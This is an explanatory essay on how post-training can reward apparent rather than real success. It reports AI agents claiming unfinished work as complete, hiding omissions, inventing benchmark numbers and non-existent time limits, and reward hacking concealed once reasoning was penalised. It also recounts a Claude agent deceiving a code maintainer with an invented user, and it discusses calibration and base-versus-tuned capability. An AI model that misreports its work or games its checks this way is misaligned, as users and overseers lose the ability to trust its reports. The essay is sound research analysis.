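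Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on such grades. They picked values likely to make a grader favour agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and tuned a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or played down each one. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised a value than with those that played it down. That is a small effect, given that they chose the values to produce it.

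### Separating real gains from apparent ones

RLHF also makes models more useful, and few people would want to go back to a base model. But higher ratings after RLHF don't show how much of the improvement is real, because the ratings themselves may be unreliable. Tests with right answers known independently of the raters provide better evidence. Two examples are the rise from 49% to 72% in the repaired reading experiment and the fall in sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured correcting the user.

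Training has made a model more useful if more of its answers are correct, and more convincing if people accept more of its wrong answers. Both can happen at once, so researchers need to measure correctness and approval on the same work and examine approval of the wrong answers separately. Nobody has measured whether both happened in the repaired experiment.

Suppose tuning had made the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing by as much as in the original study, so that evaluators accepted 70% of them instead of 47%. Before tuning, 51 answers in 100 would be wrong, and evaluators would accept about 24 of those. After tuning, 28 would be wrong, and they would accept about 20. A user would be better off on both counts, but would catch only 30% of the model's mistakes, down from 53%.

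## How agents learn to report success they have not achieved

Wen's evaluators had ten minutes to check one short program. An agent may work for hours, change dozens of files and then hand over a one-page summary. Training produces far more such runs than people could read, so developers use automated tests and other language models to grade much of the work.

### How marking can favour a silent omission

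Tests may not cover everything in the instructions, and old tests may pass only because the agent left the old code in place. A model acting as grader can read the instructions, the changed files and the agent's summary, but the agent decides what goes in the summary. If the agent finishes nine parts of a ten-part task and reports that the tenth is missing, the grader can deduct marks at once, whereas if it lists only the nine finished parts, the grader has to notice the gap.

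Suppose an agent is given a job with one hard part. The grader gives 10 marks to work that looks complete, and 6 if it sees that the hard part failed or the agent says it skipped that part. If the agent skips the hard part without saying so, the grader notices one time in five and gives 4 marks. If the agent tries the hard part, it succeeds half the time, and a failure leaves an error that the grader always sees.

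| What the agent does | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Skips the hard part and says nothing | 8.8 |
| Tries the hard part | 8.0 |
| Skips the hard part and says so | 6.0 |

Admitting the omission would score better than silence only if the grader caught more than two-thirds of unmentioned omissions. The training algorithm then makes everything in a high-scoring run more likely, including the silence that kept the grader from deducting marks. An agent can therefore learn to leave omissions unmentioned without ever reasoning about graders.

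Ability also matters, because trying the hard part would score better than skipping it if the agent's chance of success rose above 70%. A more capable model would therefore do this part properly, but it would face the same incentive to skip on harder jobs.

### Greenblatt's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Ryan Greenblatt described this behaviour at length in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He mainly argues that AIs are improving faster at making their work seem useful than at making it useful, especially where the work is hard to check. A project seems to be going well but later turns out to have achieved much less than it appeared to.

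Greenblatt relies mostly on personal experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and gives few figures for how often the problem occurs. Much of the work was difficult research, with agents running unattended for long periods. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see far less of the problem.

On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone but reported that it had finished. In its summaries, it listed what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down the rest. It tended to skip the parts it was most likely to get wrong, and those omissions were also hard to spot.

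Telling the model to be thorough did not stop it from reporting unfinished work as complete. Greenblatt wrote a checklist for it to complete before stopping, and had the software keep it working until it printed a statement that the job was done. Sometimes it printed the statement when the job was not done. When a reviewing model pointed out a gap, the first model's replies cited time limits that did not exist or described the missing part as future work.

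Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which grew from 200,000 tokens to a million, because the trouble usually began late in a run. But Greenblatt saw much more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, in well over half of attempts on some very hard kinds of task. Greenblatt had begun giving models harder work at about the same time, so the comparison is not fair.

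A separate copy of the model, acting as reviewer, caught many of these faults, but the first copy's write-up could mislead it. Cheating runs looked better even though they achieved less, so the reviewer's ratings sometimes bore little relation to actual progress. A model that grades runs during training does much the same job and could be misled in the same way.

### A refactoring that left the old code running

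In Greenblatt's most detailed example, the task was to refactor, or reorganise, the code of a Python program. The code had to become asynchronous, so that the program could do other work while waiting for a slow operation and could be interrupted at various points. Opus 4.5 wrote a plan that covered the changes and called for testing them.

The agent then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It did not add the interruptions or test the new code. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Keeping old functions during a conversion can be good practice, but the plan was fairly clear that the whole program should be converted.

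When Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, the model did not mention the missing parts. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really done the conversion, it said it had not. Greenblatt explicitly told it to remove the old versions, but it did only part of the job and again did not say so.

Greenblatt suggests several reasons why the model might have avoided the last step. The tests called the old functions, so removing them meant either editing the tests or letting them fail, and training may have penalised both. Developers penalise editing tests because it is a common way to cheat. Switching the tests to the new functions would also have shown whether those functions worked. Avoiding the step for any of these reasons would be a response learned from how the model's work was graded, though the model may also have been unable to finish a conversion of that size.

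### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt thinks it reflects a jumble of habits that scored well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning, rather than a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. This is close to learned performativity, and Greenblatt expects the main cause to be the way reinforcement learning scores tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt infers this from the models' behaviour, but does not work at Anthropic and has not varied the reward to test it.

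In several cases, Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behavior comes from misalignment and how much from a lack of ability. Given a hard problem with complicated constraints, a model often solves an easier version that has no value. It may not understand why the constraints matter, or it may not check because training did not penalize the easier solution. Agents also avoid testing a finished program from end to end. They may have learned that failed tests lower their scores, or they may just have poor judgement about testing.

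Running out of context is another possible cause. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window was full, and a model could learn to do that because unfinished runs scored badly. This would explain why a model stops early, but not why its summary omits the work it didn't finish.

### Whether an admission shows that the model knew

When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt later found that the machines did not work and asked about it, the agent's reply showed that it had detected the script's failure.

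An agent that reports a failure only when asked about it directly may be working out the answer for the first time. While an agent is working, it has to choose the next step, and it may never compare the result with the instructions. A direct question makes that comparison the whole task, and the evidence is already in the text the model is reading.

Asking an agent whether it has finished a job also hints at the answer, because people are more likely to ask if they suspect it hasn't. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, Claude 1.3 almost always backed down when challenged, even when it had been right. Newer models may be much less suggestible, but Greenblatt once asked one to look for problems where there were none, and it kept asking where the problem was. A proper test would ask agents that had finished their work the same question and count how many wrongly said they hadn't.

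Giving the record of the run to a fresh copy of the model would also help. If the copy spotted the omission just as quickly, the original model's admission would show only that the omission was visible in the record. Greenblatt suspects that asking Opus 4.5 about its motives reveals little more than this test would.

Even on the cautious reading, these admissions suggest that lack of capability was not the only problem, since the agent could interpret the evidence correctly. It had either learned to leave out faults or never learned to look for them. A better reward might correct both, which is the idea behind training models to admit faults.

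### Evidence from models' written reasoning

A later study, *why do models task game*, offers better evidence about what models notice, because it examined the reasoning they write before they act or answer. It defines task gaming as taking actions that seem to complete a task but do not.

In one task, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had to add an automatic check to a program and fix any errors the check found. The check found 258, and the model often looked for ways to avoid fixing them. When researchers then asked whether the task was fully complete and correct, the model noted a fault in its reasoning 92% of the time but disclosed one in its answer only 33% of the time. In a number-guessing puzzle where it could cheat by reading the answer from a file, the figures were 62% and 15%. Failure to notice the faults cannot explain these differences. The model had also described its shortcuts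 as cheating in its reasoning during the tasks.

DeepSeek v4 Pro behaved differently when asked to make a web page draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. In one run, an overloaded machine made the timings unreliable, and the model never measured a time below the limit. When the researchers reran the final stage 100 times, the model reported made-up benchmark results in 38 of the reruns. An automated reviewer then asked whether the speed had been verified, and the model made up measurements in 109 of 691 replies. So a direct question does not always produce an admission, at least when another program asks it.

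The reasoning before these false reports usually contained no plan to deceive, and often did little more than note that it was time to summarise the work, though written reasoning can omit things that affected the answer. The researchers suggest that models may have acquired the habit of writing misleading summaries from training against reward models, which fits Greenblatt's idea of apparent-success-seeking.

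Other tests changed a model's incentives. DeepSeek had to write a program that passed six checks, one of which was wrong, so an honest solution could pass only five. It cheated more than ten times as often when it got no marks for passing fewer than six as when it got five-sixths of the marks for passing five. In a related test, letting the model ask the user a question cut cheating from 12.2% to 0.4%. Ability cannot explain these differences, because the model was the same throughout. However, these tests changed the marks the model expected, so they do not show how training gave it the tendency to cheat.

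The study also found that some false reports depended on whether the model expected a check. In 2 of 77 runs of the chart task, DeepSeek met the time limit by spoiling the charts' appearance and then marked the work as ready. When the researchers restarted from just before one of these decisions and told the model that a missing automatic check was working again, the cheating stopped. The same message did not have this effect in the run on the overloaded machine, where the model had concluded that its code would probably be fast enough, which looks more like wishful judgement than concealment.

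The results do not match Greenblatt's experience with Claude. Opus 4.5 rarely cheated on the six-check task and rarely invented instructions for a program that did not exist. The researchers think their tests catch only fairly blatant gaming. Greenblatt's unusually hard, unattended projects may also bring out behaviour that short tests do not.

### When training penalised the reasoning

If a model's reasoning reveals a shortcut, a developer might be tempted to penalise that reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google did this by accident. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

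Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These last figures are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's work. If the number of hacks grew at the same rate as the signs of hacking, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, roughly a fourfold increase, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would still have been mentioning most of its hacks, though in fewer words.

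The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, so the penalty likely caused the drop in the first. The result concerns a model's reasoning, whereas Greenblatt's complaint is about reports to users. Still, it supports the part of the mechanism that is hardest to see from outside, which is that penalizing a model for mentioning a fault can train it to stop mentioning the fault without fixing it.

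### Whether newer models are more honest

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, was more hopeful in early 2026. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, published on Windows on Theory, he writes that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. But he does not think the improvement is keeping up with the higher stakes, and he lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the unsolved problems. The graphs are "fake" in that they illustrate intuitions rather than plot data.

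The system cards that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety also report progress. Greenblatt quotes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which calls it Anthropic's best-aligned model so far on nearly everything the company could measure. Greenblatt had not used the model but was sceptical, partly because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also sounded reassuring. Mythos Preview still hacked about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to present its models well, but its tests may also be accurate for typical use and miss the kind of work Greenblatt does.

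Barak and Greenblatt could both be right. Suppose an older model fails 40 of 100 tasks and reports 20 of those failures as successes. A newer model fails 20 of the same 100 tasks and reports 12 of those failures as successes. The user gets fewer false reports, so the newer model looks more honest. But it misreports 60% of its failures, up from 50%, and if the user responds by giving it harder tasks, the false reports will return. To separate honesty from ability, a test needs to measure the share of failures that a model reports accurately, preferably on tasks that each model fails about equally often.

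Greenblatt's forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as current tasks are for today's. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. The forecasts are compatible with Greenblatt's view that poor marking causes the behaviour, because developers have strong commercial reasons to fix failures that customers notice. Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it.

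Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports their warning that training rewards models for high scores and does not teach them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. When a project maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to argue that the request was reasonable.

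Christiano told the audience there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the odds at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he estimated the risk over the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The Claude agent in his example deceived someone to finish its task, whereas Greenblatt's agents more often stopped early and presented the task as finished. Rewarding apparent success could encourage both, but one extreme case is weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive false reports.

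## What happens to calibration between the base model and the finished product

Without a copy of Claude from before post-training, Greenblatt could not test whether post-training had caused the false reports. Confidence is easier to study because Meta, Google and Alibaba have published several models in both base and tuned versions, and researchers can give both versions the same questions. If post-training teaches a model to look successful, the tuned version should be more overconfident than the base model, and it usually is. But by most measures, a model also becomes overconfident if training only teaches it to commit to its best guess, rather than to look successful.

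### How to score confidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. They then average the differences, counting each bin in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it needs no bins. Zero is perfect on both measures.

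Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. It is 90% confident in five answers, four of them right, and 60% confident in the other five, two of them right. The first group is off by 10 points and the second by 20, so the ECE is 0.15. The squared errors add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. The table compares this with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
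|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on the first five, 80% on the others | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

A model that always gives 60% confidence gets a perfect ECE here, although its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. This problem shows up in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that gives 100% and 80% has the worst ECE, but its AUROC matches the original's, so a user could learn to discount its claims. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) therefore treats AUROC as a measure of ranking rather than calibration.

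Studies also disagree partly because they measure confidence in different ways. Some use the probability that the model gives to a token, such as the letter B on a multiple-choice question. Some ask the model how sure it is. Others ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears, so if seven of ten replies are "Paris", the model's confidence is 70%. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Stated confidence is the most relevant to learned performativity, because people using a chatbot normally see only its words, but most before-and-after comparisons use token probabilities or agreement between repeated answers.

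### The early evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. Its two plots show token-probability confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI called the base model "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so the tuned model had not lost its knowledge of the answers. RLHF also greatly improved performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

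A year earlier, Anthropic researchers had reported the same problem. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that an RLHF model appeared very poorly calibrated, and that changing one setting, the sampling temperature, to 2.5 largely corrected this. Raising the temperature evens out a model's probabilities. At temperature T, each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At 2.5, an option with 97% would drop to about 68% if three others had 1% each, but it would still be the most likely.

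The same temperature setting largely fixed calibration on three different tests. RLHF had therefore exaggerated the model's preferences by a similar amount in each case, and the model still contained the information about which answers were doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

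Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, looked for the same information in the written replies of tuned models. They gave ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 factual questions, and compared each model's stated confidence with how often its answers agreed across ten replies to the same question. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.024 for stated percentages and 0.078 for agreement. On science questions the two were close, at 0.201 and 0.219, but the ECE for stated percentages fell to 0.056 when GPT-4 had to give four guesses with a probability for each. Claude 1 was less good at stating its confidence, and on the science questions its stated percentages were worse calibrated than its agreement.

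Tuned models could often report doubt that didn't show in their repeated answers, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to hide it. But Tian and colleagues had no figures for the confidence base models state, and few people ask a chatbot for four guesses and a percentage.

### Six open models before and after tuning

Developers seldom publish such comparisons now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. The newer evidence therefore comes from open models.

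*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six of these models with their base models on MMLU. It uses token probabilities and scores the confidence in all four options, not just the chosen one.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
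| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.24 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated after tuning. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.16, and most of the rise remained when the researchers prompted the tuned models without the usual chat format. The increase ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma, so it probably depends a good deal on how the developer tuned the model.

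The researchers also asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones. Post-training made stated confidence less well calibrated, but the base models already had almost two-thirds of the final error. Some of their error may be only because base models are bad at producing a percentage on request.

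A comparison of the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 hints at what changes. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 12 replies to each question and used the variation among them to predict whether the model was right. On two sets of factual questions, the AUROC of these predictions, out of 100, was lower for the chat model than for the base model: 79.2 against 87.5 on TriviaQA, and 68.1 against 77.8 on Natural Questions. The chat model's certainty was therefore a poorer guide to which answers were right, and discounting it uniformly would not help.

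Then they spread the 12 replies over six rewordings of the question. The base model's scores hardly changed, but the chat model's rose to 83.6 and 73.1, recovering about half of the loss. The chat model gave a consistent answer to each wording, but that answer sometimes differed between wordings, so some of its uncertainty showed only when the wording varied. Using few samples can also exaggerate the loss. If a model gives the same reply 12 times to many questions, those questions get tied scores, and AUROC falls even if the model is slightly less certain about some of them.

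### Which kind of training does the damage

Text prediction tends to calibrate a model as a side effect, because training corrects probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, as Kalai and colleagues also argue. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that this works when a model can tell, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. They ran more than 650 experiments, measuring agreement across 50 replies to each question. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while tuned models were often overconfident.

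Supervised tuning works much like text prediction, so Nakkiran and colleagues expected it to harm calibration less than reinforcement learning does. They checked three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B, which was well calibrated after supervised tuning but less so after reinforcement learning or DPO on identical data.

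An older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found the reverse. Supervised tuning on instructions significantly damaged calibration, and RLHF afterwards did little further damage. The damage grew with longer tuning and with poorly matched synthetic data. The results most likely differ because the training examples differed. A model that imitates correct answers to test questions is still learning to predict what is right, but one that imitates long, confident replies can learn to sound confident on subjects where it lacks knowledge, even if training never rewards confidence.

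RLVR has its own version of the problem. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models on common-sense questions and content moderation, once with supervised tuning and once with RLVR. These are the results for the largest model on CommonsenseQA:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.5% | 0.168 |
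| Supervised tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| RLVR | 83.8% | 0.148 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gave higher accuracy than supervised tuning. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly after RLVR, but only because accuracy had risen. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was about 97% for the starting model and 99% after RLVR. After supervised tuning, it was at most 87%.

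The comparison isn't quite even, because the supervised models answered directly and the RLVR models reasoned first. Once a model has written several paragraphs concluding that the answer is B, the letter B is almost certain to come next, however poor the reasoning was. Yaldiz and colleagues point out that the probability of the final letter then carries little information about whether the answer is right. Much of the apparent overconfidence after reasoning therefore comes from measuring confidence at the final letter.

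In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics. On problems from the AIME, an American competition, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. A version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even as the model's mathematics improved.

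### Base models are not calibrated everywhere

Ma and colleagues also found that their models were overconfident before RLVR. On problems from the AMC, an easier competition, every model had an ECE above 0.3. They call these base models, but Qwen3-8B has a setting that turns its reasoning on and off, so it had apparently already been through post-training. The starting models that Yaldiz and colleagues used seem to have been through it too. These results show that RLVR is not the only source of overconfidence, but they are weak evidence about the calibration of models trained only to predict text.

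Evidence from real base models is better, but mixed. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through mathematics problems, the models became underconfident. The most common answer to a school-level problem was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts contained a mistake and ended with a different number. If a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time and that answer is nearly always right, training it to give that answer more often would improve its calibration.

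Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but much less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Even the largest model avoided that choice, and accuracy dropped a good deal. This looks a little like reluctance to admit that no good answer is available, but these models had not been trained on rewards from a grader. Some behaviour that resembles bluffing in a finished product may therefore already have been present in the base model.

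### Reasoning models often state their confidence better

If RLVR simply taught models to bluff, reasoning models should be worse at saying how sure they are. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found the opposite. They had models choose one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and compared six reasoning models with ordinary tuned models from the same families. On six sets of questions, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The tables give identical figures for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3, which looks like a copying error, so the count may be slightly off.)

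On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5's ordinary tuned version was right 72% of the time and a reasoning model from the same family 73% of the time, but their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.129 and 0.042. Greater accuracy therefore does not explain the reasoning model's better calibration. The ordinary model had put more than 80% of its answers in two confidence ranges, centred on 85% and 95%.

The improvement seems to come from the reasoning itself. Confidence became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and calibration got worse when the researchers removed the parts where a model considered alternatives or backtracked. Ordinary models also improved when shown examples of such reasoning. This fits Tian's result with four guesses and suggests that some overconfidence comes from not checking for reasons the answer might be wrong, which is closer to a capability shortfall than to a habit of concealing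 uncertainty.

Yoon compared reasoning models with other tuned models, so reasoning models may still be worse calibrated than base models. Yoon's findings also don't contradict the RLVR results, which used token probabilities rather than the confidence models put into words. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's confidence can be useful before it reasons and unreliable afterwards, or the other way round. There is probably no single answer to whether reinforcement learning ruins calibration.

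### Committing to a guess, or bluffing

Consider a group of questions on which a model cannot tell which of two answers is right, although answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Text prediction favours giving A a probability of 60%. Now suppose training gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model says A with probability a, its average reward is

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

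This is highest when a is 1, so the model learns to say A every time. Its agreement is then 100% but its accuracy is 60%, so its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.40. The model has nonetheless become more useful, because someone who asks once now gets a right answer 60% of the time, up from 52%. Training has narrowed the distribution of answers without teaching the model to claim anything about its confidence.

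A model rewarded only for correctness, with nothing to keep its answers varied, gains nothing by keeping some probability on a second, different answer. Ma and colleagues offer a general proof that such a reward leads the model to put all its probability on a single solution. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because spreading probability over several correct solutions earns just as much. Still, a model that has learned to commit to one answer on training problems may also commit on new problems that it gets wrong.

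Narrowing explains much of the evidence, including why changing the temperature repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF model, why GPT-4 could state doubts that its repeated answers did not show, and why rewording the questions restored some of Llama 2's uncertainty. A model would be bluffing only if its words also claimed more than the evidence available to it supports.

Some loss of calibration is desirable. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that avoids false statements should depart from the calibration that text prediction produces, for example by saying "I don't know" instead of guessing a birthday. This argument doesn't apply to the MMLU results, because the models had no option to abstain and the tuned ones put too much probability on wrong answers.

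The strongest sign of something beyond narrowing is an experiment in which the answer stayed fixed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question and an answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by 18 percentage points on average when they stated a percentage and by 27 when they chose from a scale of words. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

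A lack of knowledge cannot explain that difference, because the question and answer were identical. It looks like a learned habit of standing by whatever the assistant has said. Rewards could have produced this habit. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues showing that the reward models used in RLHF often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are right. Supervised tuning could also have produced it, since the assistant's replies in the training examples are presumably meant to be correct.

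Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to damage a model's calibration deliberately. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and added a bonus for confident language. After 750 training steps, the model's expected calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions went from 0.097 to 0.103. This change was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not produce the "collapse" in the title. The training may have been too weak, as the model had corrected the planted error in two of three trial prompts beforehand. The test also measured the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D rather than the confidence of its wording, so it could have missed overconfidence in the model's language.

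## What the base model could already do, and what tuned models know but do not say

Calibration cannot show whether a tuned model that gives a confident wrong answer could have given the right one. Post-training can add an ability, make the model use an existing ability more often, or teach it to leave out information that its network has registered. Researchers have tested the first two possibilities by giving base and tuned models hundreds of attempts at each problem. For the third, they have examined the network's internal activity while it answers.

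### Hundreds of attempts at one problem

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, came up earlier as a flattering way to judge a demonstration. With a large k it has another use, which is to find out whether a model can solve a problem at all. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a benchmark score is the average over all its problems. In practice, researchers generate a fixed number of answers and work out what share of all possible groups of k would contain a right one. If one answer in ten is right, half of the possible groups of five contain it, so pass@5 is 50%.

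Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set, and tuning raises that chance to 60% on four-fifths of the problems but cuts it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

The base model overtakes the tuned model at 32 attempts. Almost anyone would still prefer the tuned model, because a hundred attempts help only someone who can pick out the right one. But the tuned model can no longer solve a fifth of the problems at all, and a test that allowed one attempt would not reveal this.

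### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six sets of mathematics problems, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained by RLVR. They also tested programming problems and mathematics problems that included pictures, but the starting models for those tests had already had some tuning.

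The RLVR models were well ahead on the first attempt. Somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The researchers also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems:

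| Version | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of RLVR | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. The version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts, so these models were not too small to learn more.

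The narrowing is less universal than the paper's wording suggests. Models trained with three of the six algorithms tested scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on the competition problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. A safer reading is that RLVR added very little to the range of problems the model could solve in these experiments, and that prolonging the training reduced that range somewhat.

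### Lucky answers and narrow training

One objection is that many of the base model's successes were luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a success only if the reasoning was also right, as judged by another AI model. By that measure, the RLVR model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier sets, because the base model soon found properly reasoned solutions, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

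Yue and colleagues expected this objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. For 24 of 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely solved, it had reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once. The same was true of five of six rarely solved AIME problems, though that sample is too small to settle much. But the base models also caught up on programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard. Luck probably inflates the AIME curves a good deal without explaining the whole pattern.

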